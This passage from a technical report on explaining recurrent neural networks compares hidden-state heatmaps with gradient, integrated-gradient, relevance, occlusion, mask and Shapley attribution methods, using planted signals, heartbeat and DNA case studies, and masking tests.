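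The scores are low even for the best network, partly because they compare the saliency with the absolute values of the input, including the noise outside the box. If a box covered every feature for 30 of the 100 steps, a perfect map, with 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere, would score only about 0.23. The scores are therefore better for comparing networks than for judging how good any one map is.

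### What input-cell attention changes

Input-cell attention gives the LSTM access to all the inputs so far at every step. If X_t is the matrix of inputs up to step t, the network computes

A_t = softmax(W_2 tanh(W_1 X_tᵀ))

M_t = A_t X_t

and feeds M_t to the LSTM in place of x_t. Each row of A_t is a set of weights that add up to 1, so each row of M_t is a weighted average of past inputs. In their experiments, the researchers averaged these rows into a single vector. The last step now has a direct connection to every input, and the gradient no longer has to pass through all the steps in between.

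The remedy changes the network instead of explaining the original one, and it has drawbacks. When the position of the box varied, input-cell attention was 77.6% accurate, compared with 100% for attention over hidden states. But the saliency from input-cell attention matched the box better, by 0.104 to 0.060. Saliency that matches the planted signal well therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses the signal well.

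The remedy, input-cell attention, also makes hidden-state heatmaps harder to interpret. In an ordinary LSTM, an early input can affect a late state only through the states in between. With input-cell attention, the network can use that input directly at any later step, so a sudden change in the state may come from an earlier input instead of the current one.

Ismail and colleagues found the same fading in more realistic data. They trained LSTMs on brain scans to recognise which task a person was performing. In these recordings, a rest period followed the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it contained no useful information. Even so, more than 70% of the features with the highest LSTM saliency came from the rest period. This is strong evidence of a bias towards late steps, because the researchers knew the rest period was irrelevant.

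Gradients can also grow with distance. If every step multiplied the derivative by 1.05, an input 80 steps before the end would seem 50 times as important as an equal input at the end. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general problem that relevance scores from different layers may not be comparable. It defines relevance so that the total over all paths through a network is 1, and it covers recurrent networks by unrolling them into a layer for each step. Normalising stops the total from growing or shrinking between layers, but the rule that divides it among the units can still be wrong. The main experiments use an image classifier, so it remains to be shown how well the method locates evidence in long sequences.

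### Building a mask and scoring a map

More recent studies of time series use planted signals to compare many attribution methods at once. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, build each series by adding background noise to a feature that is zero outside a window of time steps. The mask is a list with a 1 for each step inside the window and a 0 for every other step. The window's position is random, so a network can't use it to classify the series. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, turns this procedure into a software package that records the mask automatically.

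There are several ways to score a map against a mask, and they reward different things. Suppose a series has ten steps, the signal is at steps 4 and 5, and the map has the value 5 at step 4, 1 at step 5, 4 at step 6 and 0 elsewhere:

- The pointing game checks whether the highest value is inside the window. It is, so the map passes.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total that lies inside the window, here 6 out of 10, or 0.6.
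- Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top steps as the window has and counts how many are inside it. The top two are steps 4 and 6, so the score is 0.5.
- The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, uses the whole ranking. It measures how many wrong steps come up as one goes down the list until all the right ones have appeared.

*TimeSliver* (2026) also uses a mask of zeros and ones and the AUPRC. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of steps inside the window, so a high AUPRC is easier to reach when the window is long. Baer and colleagues correct for this by subtracting that share from the AUPRC and dividing the result by 1 minus the share. An AUPRC of 0.6 becomes 0.50 if the window covers 20% of the series, but only 0.33 if it covers 40%.

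All these scores assume that the network uses only the planted signal. Baer warns that a network may instead learn a shortcut if the data contain other differences between the classes. Scaling each series to the same mean and standard deviation, a routine step, can create such a difference. For example, if a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 is added to 40% of a series of noise with a standard deviation of 1, scaling reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the rest of the series to about 0.91. With an amplitude of 2, it falls to about 0.75. A network could then distinguish the classes partly by the background noise, and a map that correctly showed this would get a low score.

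A mask can also leave out evidence on purpose. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, made four data sets with three classes, in which each series has 128 steps and four channels. The evidence is one or two motifs of 16 steps, such as a square wave or a bump. Two of the data sets also have a weak shift along the whole of the last channel, which depends on the class but isn't in the mask. The other two have strong distractors that have nothing to do with the class. The AUPRC scores include those of AnchorMoE, a classifier that adds up contributions from short pieces of the series:

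| Method | One motif and shift | Two motifs and shift | Two motifs, one distractor | Two motifs, three distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.199 | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.396 |
| Plain gradient | 0.148 | 0.317 | 0.512 | 0.492 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.458 | 0.734 | 0.657 |
| FIT | 0.353 | 0.510 | 0.578 | 0.589 |
| AnchorMoE's own contributions | 0.584 | 0.643 | 0.799 | 0.746 |

Plain gradients score below random only on the two data sets with the shift. The gradients may be right, although Xie and colleagues treat this result as a failure. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, so averaging it over 128 steps leaves an uncertainty of only 0.016. A network could easily detect even a small shift, and its gradients should then be spread along the last channel. This would lower the score because the mask contains only the motifs.

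Training the same network without the shift would show whether the gradients improve. Until then, the scores on these two data sets measure how well each method finds the motifs, but the network may use other information too. The data sets with distractors are a fairer test because the distractors carry no information about the class.

### Why scores differ between classes

A method can do well on one class and badly on another in the same data set. Baer and colleagues studied this with eight data sets, which combine four feature shapes (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave and a rising trend) with two differences between the classes. The feature in class 1 is either twice as strong as in class 0 or twice as long, at 60 of 150 steps instead of 30. They trained two convolutional networks and tested gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

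The attributions matched the mask better for class 1 than for class 0 in seven of the eight data sets. With sine waves of different strength, for example, one network's gradients scored 0.573 for class 1 and 0.139 for class 0.

The researchers also used a deletion test. They replaced the steps with the highest attributions with zeros or noise, recorded the predicted probability, and repeated this for the lowest-ranked steps. If the attributions are good, removing the top steps should lower the predicted probability more. Class 0 did better on this test in six of the eight data sets. The correlation between the two scores for individual series was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29 depending on the data set and class.

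Part of the difference probably comes from the attributions themselves, since a weak feature is harder to separate from noise than a strong one. But the mask may also be unfair to class 0. When the classes differ in feature length, a series belongs to class 0 because its feature stops after 30 steps. The noise that follows is therefore evidence too, because a class 1 series would still have the feature there. Those steps can help a network identify the class, but the mask excludes them. The chloroplast study had the same problem with sequences that lack a motif.

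Baer and colleagues suggest that attributions for level shifts similarly mark the points where the level changes instead of the whole window. The two edges may be enough for a network to measure the length of a shift, but a map that marks only the edges covers little of the mask.

The deletion test can also favour one class because of how the network classifies noise. Once the feature is deleted, the network still outputs a class, although it was never trained on series without a feature. If it tends to output class 1 for noise, deleting the feature from a class 0 series changes the prediction, while deleting it from a class 1 series changes little. Class 0 would then score better even if the attributions were equally good for both classes. Reporting the network's prediction for pure noise would show whether this is happening.

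Scores for a hidden-state heatmap should be reported separately for each class. An average over both classes could hide that the heatmap highlights a feature when it is present but fails to highlight the evidence when the feature is absent.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these comparisons scores the size of the hidden state as an attribution. Ismail and colleagues test only gradient saliency, and the networks of Baer and colleagues are not recurrent. Xie and colleagues compare nine methods with AnchorMoE's own contributions, but hidden-state size isn't among them. Running the experiment would take little more than existing software and a small LSTM:

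1. Generate noise with 100 steps and plant a ramp of ten steps that rises in class A and falls in class B. The two ramps contain the same values in opposite order, so scaling can't reveal the class. Add an identical bump to both classes as a distractor, and record a mask for the ramp only.
2. Make separate data sets with the ramp near the beginning, in the middle, at the end and at random positions.
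3. Train LSTMs with each readout: last state, average, max-pooling, attention and separate weights for every position. Use several random starting points. Keep only networks that classify new series accurately and fall to chance when noise replaces the ramp.
4. Score the norm of the hidden state against the mask, separately for each class, position and readout. Do the same for untrained networks, to see how much of the score comes from training.

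The other maps in this report could go through the same test. One is the change in the hidden state from step to step, which *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* uses to measure the current input's influence. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) calculates a phrase's contribution from the hidden states and gates, usually in a single forward pass. This method uses nearly the same data as a heatmap, so any advantage over the heatmap would show what the gates and the readout add.

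The one-unit network from earlier gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose it keeps a fraction a of its state at each step and receives ten inputs of 1 in a row, with zeros everywhere else. The share of each map that falls on those ten steps is:

| Map | Steps 11–20 | Steps 46–55 | Steps 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the state, a = 0.9 | 41% | 42% | 100% |
| Size of the state, a = 0.99 | 9% | 13% | 100% |
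| Size of the change, a = 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Size of the change, a = 0.99 | 64% | 73% | 100% |

A map with the same value at every step would score 10%. When the network has a long memory and the signal comes early, a map of the state's size scores slightly lower than that. The same map scores perfectly when the signal comes at the end, because there are no later steps for the state to carry it into. An experiment that used only late signals would therefore make heatmaps look far better than they are.

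The readout should matter because it affects what the network learns to store. With a last-state readout, the network has to store information about an early ramp for 80 steps, so at least some units will probably stay changed for that long. With an average readout, a unit that stays on for 80 steps adds 80 times as much to the score as one that responds for a single step, so training may favour long responses. Max-pooling and attention need only one strong response, so a network with either could return to its resting state after the ramp, and its heatmap might be quite accurate.

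The scoring should allow for a short delay, since a network can't distinguish a rising ramp from a falling one at the first step. Its response may peak at the end of the ramp or just after it, and a peak one step outside the mask would fail the pointing game. Reporting the distance from the ramp to the peak would distinguish this small delay from a peak 50 steps away.

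## Tests that change the input, and comparison with other attribution methods

Real data have no planted signal to score a heatmap against, but one can still change part of the input, run the network again and see whether the class score changes. Occlusion, learned masks and Shapley values all work this way. Gradient and relevance methods instead calculate an input's effect from the network's derivatives and weights. All these methods are alternatives to the hidden-state heatmap and can also be used to check it.

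### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

Gradient saliency is the size of the derivative ∂S_c/∂x_t of the class score. It measures how much a very small change to each input would change the score, which can differ a lot from how much each input contributed. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that computing it takes one backward pass through the network, however long the input is.

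In the DNA network with a last-state readout, the saliency of the fragment ACTGGC is 0.03 at each of the first three letters, then 0.36, 0.82 and 1.37. The T produces the whole score but is among the darkest positions, while the final C is the brightest. This is because the T has already pushed unit 1 close to its maximum, so strengthening it slightly would hardly change the score, but adding a small amount of T at the last position would raise it considerably. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the false peak at the C, but attributes only 0.03 of the 0.56 score to the T.

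Gradients in LSTMs can also fade with distance, as the planted boxes showed. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports a similar pattern in intensive-care data, where gradient and Shapley methods tended to give the current time step the highest score and neglect earlier ones.

Integrated gradients deal with the saturated unit by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x⁰, such as all zeros, to the real input x. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, give the formula as

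IG_i = (x_i − x_i⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂x_i dα

The values add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x⁰). In the DNA example, the T gets 0.56 because the average includes weak versions of the T that leave unit 1 unsaturated. Every other letter gets 0. In practice, 20 to 50 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

The result depends on the baseline. Suppose the one-unit network that keeps nine tenths of its state, with a last-state readout, receives the inputs 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. With a baseline of zeros, input 2 gets 0.73 and the others get 0. With a baseline of ones, input 2 gets 0 and the others get −0.66, −0.81, −0.90 and −1.00. Both maps are correct, since each explains the difference from its own baseline. A flat line may be a reasonable baseline for a heart recording, but zero is a poor baseline for blood pressure because it isn't a neutral value.

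### Relevance propagation and contextual decomposition

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it backwards, dividing it at each layer according to what each input added. If unit j receives the sum z_j of terms a_i w_ij, where a_i is an activation and w_ij a weight, then input i gets the relevance

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

A small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and the usual rule for these products gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. This preserves the total relevance but ignores inputs that act only through a gate. Suppose a word sets a forget gate to 0.1, cutting a stored value from 1 to 0.1. Blanking the word would restore the other 0.9, yet the word gets no relevance for closing the gate.

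Contextual decomposition measures what a chosen phrase contributes. It splits each state into h_t = β_t + γ_t, where β_t comes from the phrase alone and γ_t involves anything outside it, and carries both parts forward through the LSTM. Since the tanh of a sum isn't the sum of the tanhs, the method gives β the average of its effect when added first and when added last:

½ [tanh(β) + tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

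After the last step, multiplying the readout weights by β_T gives the phrase's contribution. This suits phrases such as "not good", whose meaning depends on the combination of words. But the method assigns interactions between the phrase and its surroundings to γ by convention, and each phrase needs its own pass, with 5,050 possible phrases in a sequence of 100 steps.

### Occlusion, learned masks and Shapley values

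Occlusion replaces a window U of the input with a neutral value k and measures the fall in the score:

O(U) = S_c(x) − S_c(x with U set to k)

Carry-over is not a problem, because the network recomputes every later state without the evidence. The researcher has to choose k and the window width, and the method needs one forward pass per window. It also misses evidence that occurs twice, because the network can still use one copy when the other is removed.

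*Failure Modes* found that maps explaining a prediction at one time step often included scores influenced by later observations, especially when the maps were made with occlusion or similar methods. In a network that only reads forwards, such scores must be errors, so looking for them is a useful way to check the software.

A learned mask deletes several parts at once. It gives every step a value m_t between 0 and 1, replaces x_t with m_t x_t + (1 − m_t) k, and searches for the mask that minimises

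λ₁ Σ(1 − m_t) + λ₂ Σ|m_(t+1) − m_t| + S_c(masked x)

The first term limits how much the mask deletes, the second keeps the mask smooth, and the third lowers the class score. The result is a small deletion that removes the evidence for the class, including both copies if the evidence appears twice. The search can also find an artefact, an odd pattern that lowers the score only because the network handles it badly.

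Shapley values average the effect of adding an input over every possible order of adding them. With n inputs, where S_c(U) is the score when only the inputs in U are present, input i gets

φ_i = Σ_U [|U|! (n − |U| − 1)! / n!] [S_c(U ∪ {i}) − S_c(U)]

where the sum runs over all sets U without i. An exact calculation for 20 inputs needs over a million runs. KernelSHAP therefore samples the sets, and TimeSHAP, a version for sequences, reduces the number of inputs by grouping time steps. Most of the sampled sequences have large parts missing, so they look nothing like the training data.

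The earlier example of two Ts in a row, with a final activation of 0.995, shows how far these methods can differ. They assign these amounts to the two letters:

| Method | First T | Second T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0015 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion of one letter | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Shapley values | 0.39 | 0.61 |

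Contextual decomposition gives the same numbers as Shapley values here. The last three rows each add up to the full activation, apart from rounding, but they divide it differently. A researcher who compares a heatmap with only one of these methods is therefore partly testing whether the heatmap follows that method's convention for dividing the activation.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers often plot the weights α_t of an attention readout as an explanation. These weights are positive and the same for every class, so they can't show which class a state supports. They also apply to hidden states rather than inputs. In the DNA network with attention, the states at the three letters after the T together get 55% of the weight, although those letters add nothing to the evidence for a T.

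Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, and whether different weights would change the prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes their answer to both questions as largely no. The weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words, although those two measures agreed well with each other. To test the second question, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights and also searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the prediction, and they found many alternative weights that gave the same prediction.

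Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, challenged the assumptions behind these tests. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that adversarial weights performed less reliably than learned ones, so the earlier experiments had not ruled out attention as an explanation. Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to produce adversarial weights failed both for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

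Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offered a reason why shuffling often changes so little: the LSTM's states at different positions resemble each other. If all the states were identical, any set of weights would give the same average. They measured the resemblance with conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean state of the sequence:

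conicity = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄)

A value of 1 means that all states point in the same direction. LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77 on 14 data sets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions.

The states share a large common part but also differ considerably, so the researchers' description of them as very similar is somewhat too strong as a general description. If all states have the same length, the average cosine between two of them is about the square of the conicity, so between 0.18 and 0.59 here. On a heatmap, the common part appears as stripes along the whole sequence, and subtracting the sequence's mean state would make the differences easier to see.

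How much attention disagrees with gradients also depends on the measure used. Jain and Wallace used a rank correlation, which Mohankumar and colleagues consider misleading because the order of many near-zero weights is mostly noise. With an ordinary correlation, attention and gradients agreed fairly well on film reviews (0.80) but poorly on recognising paraphrased questions (0.19).

In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the text but got 28.6% of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights are implausible as explanations. But the state at a full stop may contain a summary of the sentence. If so, a high weight there correctly shows which state the readout used, though it doesn't show that the full stop itself mattered.

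Training an LSTM with a penalty on conicity cut punctuation's share to 3.1% and raised the correlation between attention and gradients on 13 of the 14 data sets. Accuracy changed little on most data sets but fell from 63.1% to 58.2% on questions about news articles. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) attributes the disagreement between saliency methods on recurrent networks partly to similar hidden states. It tests the conicity penalty and another that keeps each state close to its own input vector. Both penalties apply during training, so they make a new network easier to explain but don't help with an existing one.

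### Four techniques on heartbeats

Heart recordings allow a comparison with medical knowledge. In *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) cut 89,670 single heartbeats, each 216 time steps long, from the recordings of 47 patients. They sorted the beats into four classes: normal, right bundle branch block (a delay in the signal to the right side of the heart), paced by a pacemaker, and premature ventricular contraction (an early beat that starts in the lower chambers). They split the patients into 33 for training, 5 for choosing the model and 9 for testing. An LSTM with one layer of 128 units classified 80.3% of the test beats correctly. This figure overstates the model's ability because normal beats are much more common than the others.

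They tried four techniques:

- Prefix readouts, the running predictions described earlier, started at "normal" and switched to the correct class only at the very end in all the heartbeats shown. They showed when the decision changed but not which part of the beat had changed it.
- Gradients gave the least interpretable maps. The same was true for a second LSTM that read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time with 98.7% accuracy.
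- Occlusion found recognisable features, but the result depended on the width of the window. On the digits, windows of 2 steps missed features that seemed important, while windows of 10 stretched the bright regions too far. The researchers settled on 25 steps for the heartbeats.
- Learned masks, which took 500 rounds of optimisation per sequence, gave the clearest maps.

A cardiologist helped interpret the maps. For right bundle branch block, occlusion and the mask both highlighted the wide S wave that doctors look for, and the mask also marked a small bump before the main peak. For paced beats, the mask marked the pacemaker's narrow spike, whereas occlusion marked a later part of the beat. For premature contractions, the network seemed to use the relative size of two waves. Doctors mainly use the duration of the QRS complex, and the maps couldn't show whether the network did too.

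To compare the techniques by number, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby scaled every map from 0 to 1 and deleted all steps above a threshold. If this removed M of the T steps, the technique scored

(T − M)/T × (fall in the score of the correct class)

averaged over the test set. The first factor penalises large deletions, since deleting the whole beat might otherwise score best. Learned masks scored highest, even when the threshold was 0.9 and only the brightest steps counted.

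The rule favours learned masks, because their training objective already rewards a large fall in the class score from a small deletion. The penalty for larger deletions is also arbitrary. Deleting 10% of a beat and lowering the score by 5 gives 4.5 points, while deleting half of it and lowering the score by 10 gives 5. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby acknowledge that the rule doesn't measure whether the deleted region makes medical sense, and they chose the settings for each technique by eye. They also didn't compare the deletions with random ones of the same size. The results show that masks are efficient at finding inputs the LSTM is sensitive to, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

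### Locating a laboratory's signature in DNA

Biologists who engineer DNA make characteristic choices, such as which enzyme cutting sites to include. In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM called deteRNNt to identify which of 1,314 laboratories had designed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. It identified the right laboratory 70.1% of the time when it was also given basic facts such as the plasmid's antibiotic resistance.

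To find the influential parts, the researchers slid a window of ten letters along the sequence, replaced the letters inside it with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, and recorded the new probabilities. The network attributed one plasmid from Edward Boyden's laboratory to that laboratory with 44% probability. Replacing a mutated start codon lowered this probability by about 10 points. The mutation, from ATG to GTG, is a design choice that can differ between laboratories. Replacing several enzyme cutting sites also lowered the probability.

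The test can also find evidence against the correct answer. For another plasmid, from Christopher Voigt's laboratory, the network assigned about 25% probability to that laboratory and the same to Baojun Wang's. Masking part of a repeated sequence sharply raised the probability for Voigt's laboratory, so that part had been leading the network towards the wrong laboratory.

Alley and colleagues also ran the network on isolated fragments of the Voigt plasmid. It gave 256-letter fragments containing a common genetic part called BBa_B0015 a Voigt probability of around 10%, which is surprisingly high for a fragment. Masking had not shown this part to be critical, but the two results are compatible because a part may be enough to suggest a laboratory on its own and still be unnecessary when the rest of the plasmid is present.

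N is a fairly natural replacement symbol, because the researchers converted every ambiguous letter in their data to N before training. But the network treats common strings of letters as single symbols, so replacing a window of letters can also break up a string that extends past the window's edge. The researchers call these case studies anecdotal, since each concerns a single plasmid.

### How the methods rank in recent comparisons

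Only two of the recent comparisons below include older, gated recurrent networks. Fan and colleagues tested StageNet (a recurrent network for patient records), a version of StageNet with attention, and a transformer. Each network predicted death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes, which gave nine combinations of network and task. An attribution method scored higher if removing the features it ranked highly changed the prediction and removing the others didn't.

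Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP both beat random scores in all nine combinations. LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, did worse than random scores in three. Among the six combinations with attention, a method that weights attention by its gradients beat integrated gradients in four and took about a fifteenth of the time. KernelSHAP would take an estimated 300 hours to explain all 137,778 cases in the mortality data, or about eight seconds per case.

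The other comparison with an LSTM used simulated jet-engine data. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how many flights, or cycles, an engine had left before failure. Setting the top 20% of the LSTM's inputs to zero changed the prediction by 35.8 cycles when the inputs were ranked by integrated gradients and by 35.3 when they were ranked by occlusion. The change was only 12.6 cycles for attention, but the attention weights came from a transformer and could rank time steps but not individual sensors, so the comparison isn't a fair test of attention alone. The study also doesn't report the effect of zeroing a random 20%.

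Its most useful result for heatmaps is that retraining the network changed the maps far more than adding slight noise to the inputs. With noise, the rank correlation between maps was 0.98. Between two LSTMs trained from different random starting points, it was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Hidden-state heatmaps probably vary more between networks, because the units are partly arbitrary.

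None of the other four comparisons includes an LSTM. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested four transformer models and a hybrid of Mamba and a transformer on intensive-care records. For the hybrid, the model closest to a recurrent network, the average change after removing top-ranked events was 0.097 for the researchers' own method, 0.051 for attention, 0.049 for integrated gradients, 0.012 for both TimeSHAP and Dynamask (a learned-mask method), and 0.002 for random choices. Learned masks did far worse here than on the heartbeats, possibly because Yeo and colleagues replaced removed values with realistic ones, whereas the heartbeat study replaced them with the same constant its masks had used in training.

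In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on convolutional networks and transformers that predict what a user will watch. They masked groups of steps and correlated each group's attribution with the probability that remained, so the ideal score is −1. Integrated gradients scored between −0.91 and −0.97. Attention in a plain transformer scored −0.95 on film ratings but +0.93 on short videos, where masking the steps with the most attention lowered the probability least.

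Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about integrated gradients in *TimeSAE*, where it came last of eleven methods on a transformer and two other forecasting or classification networks. Their score is based on removing "concepts" learned by their own explanation method, rather than removing time steps, and their method came first. The low ranking of integrated gradients may be due more to this score than to the method itself.

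*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) comes closest to testing a hidden-state map. It measures how far the internal state of MOMENT, a large forecasting model, moves as the input window advances, and turns these distances into scores for earlier time steps. The resulting map passed a masking test for 96.3% of forecast steps on weather data, compared with 64.8% for TimeSHAP and 48.5% for integrated gradients. On influenza data, integrated gradients did better, passing for 76.1% of steps compared with 67.1% for the map.

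However, these results don't support reading importance from state changes. The formula gives step j the sum of the first j distances, each multiplied by a positive weight. This sum can only grow with j, so the formula ranks the steps in the same order for every series, whatever the states do. The published example concentrates on recent steps. A rule that always masks the same recent steps would pass just as often, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

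### The heatmap beside its rivals

| Method | Specific to a class? | Treatment of carry-over | Cost per sequence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state heatmap | No | Mixes earlier inputs with the current one | One forward pass | Highlights states the readout ignores |
| Attention weights | No | Leaves it in the weighted states | One forward pass | Treats a state's weight as its input's importance |
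| Gradient saliency | Yes | Traces it to earlier inputs, but may fade | One forward and one backward pass | Misses inputs that saturate a unit |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Traces it to earlier inputs | Usually 20 to 50 forward and backward passes | Depends on the baseline |
| Relevance propagation | Yes | Traces it through signals but not gates | One forward and one backward pass | Ignores inputs that act through gates |
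| Contextual decomposition | Yes | Follows a phrase's share forwards | One extended forward pass per phrase | Assigns interactions by convention |
| Occlusion | Yes | Recomputes all later states | One forward pass per window | Misses duplicated evidence |
| Learned mask | Yes | Recomputes all later states | Hundreds of forward and backward passes | Can exploit artefacts |
| Shapley values | Yes | Recomputes all later states | Often hundreds of forward passes or more | Relies on very incomplete inputs |

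A class activation map makes the heatmap specific to a class with almost no extra computation, but it does not reduce carry-over. For an existing LSTM, integrated gradients and occlusion are the most sensible methods to compare the heatmap with first, because they did well in the recent tests and fail for different reasons.

### A masking test for a heatmap

A researcher who already has a heatmap can test it directly:

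1. Reduce the heatmap of each test sequence to one number per position, and choose the brightest 10% of positions.
2. Replace the inputs at those positions, run the network again, and record the fall in the score of the originally predicted class.
3. Do the same for the dimmest 10% and for at least 19 random selections of the same size.
4. Repeat the test with other percentages and another replacement value, and report the results separately for each predicted class.

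If the bright positions matter, masking them should lower the score more than masking random or dim ones. The result can depend on how many positions are masked, so the test needs to be repeated with different percentages of them. For example, the brightest letter in the norm heatmap of ACTGGC is the second G, which is irrelevant. Masking it alone lowers the score by less than masking a random letter, which lowers it by 0.09 on average, so the heatmap fails. The brightest two letters include the T, and masking both lowers the score by 0.56, so the heatmap passes.

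Carry-over in recurrent networks makes bright positions come in runs, so the random selections should consist of runs of the same lengths. With a last-state readout, late inputs often count more, so a heatmap that simply brightens towards the end could beat random masks without locating the evidence. Masking the last 10% of every sequence is a good control for this. Another useful test is to move the mask a few steps earlier. If that lowers the score more, the bright region probably trails behind the evidence.

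A researcher can test a class-average heatmap by masking the same positions in all sequences of that class that weren't part of the average. The mask must go on the inputs, because erasing the hidden states tests whether the readout uses those states, which may contain evidence from much earlier inputs.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tested five attribution methods on four data sets and found that the effect of masking varied substantially between classes. The strategies for replacing masked values that had the best overall results often had the largest differences between classes, so a strategy chosen for its average result can still fail on a particular class.

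The blanking test can't work for classes defined by missing evidence. If a fragment contains no T, the DNA network's score for "contains a T" is already zero, and blanking letters leaves it there, so every map would fail, including a correct one. The researcher has to insert the missing evidence, such as a T, at different positions instead and see where it changes the prediction.

### The objection that masked inputs are unnatural

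Masking the middle of a heartbeat leaves a flat section unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score might fall even if the masked part contained no evidence. Comparing with random masks of the same shape partly corrects for this, since those inputs are strange too. But a gap in the middle of a spike creates sharper edges than a gap in a quiet stretch, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

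One way to make the gaps familiar to the network is to remove the top-ranked positions from the training data as well, then train a new network and measure its accuracy. This takes a lot of computation, since testing ten methods at five percentages with three random starting points requires 150 training runs. It also tests a different network, which may learn to use a second copy of the evidence that the original network ignored. If the heatmap is bright early for one class and late for the other, the new network can also identify the class from the position of the gap.

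Pandey and colleagues train only one extra network, with the same design as the original. During training, each input step has a 5% chance of being blanked, so the network learns to handle gaps. The original network supplies the attributions, and the second one measures the effect of masking 5% of the steps at a time. This takes much less computation than retraining for every method, but the gaps in the test may still differ from those in training. For example, the five most important steps of a 100-step history could be neighbours, and random masking blanks any particular run of five only about once in three million sequences. The result also applies to the original network only if both networks have learned to use the same evidence.

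Another reply is to replace the removed values with realistic ones. Yeo and colleagues compared three ways to remove a clinical measurement: deleting it, replacing it with the median for all patients, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest measurement in time. They prefer the last because it produces the most realistic records. But if a patient's temperature has been 39 degrees for hours, replacing one reading with its neighbour changes almost nothing, even if the network relies heavily on the fever. Replacing the whole run of readings would avoid this, but the new values would have to come from further away in time.

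Replacing a value with a realistic one therefore measures what it adds to its surroundings, while replacing it with a neutral one comes closer to measuring how the network responds to losing it. Menadjiev and colleagues score each method with both a neutral replacement and a realistic one from their generative model, and a heatmap can be tested the same way. If replacing its bright positions affects the prediction more than replacing random ones, but only with the neutral value, the cause may be that the altered input is unusual or that neighbouring positions duplicate the evidence. Masking longer stretches with realistic values can help distinguish these two causes.
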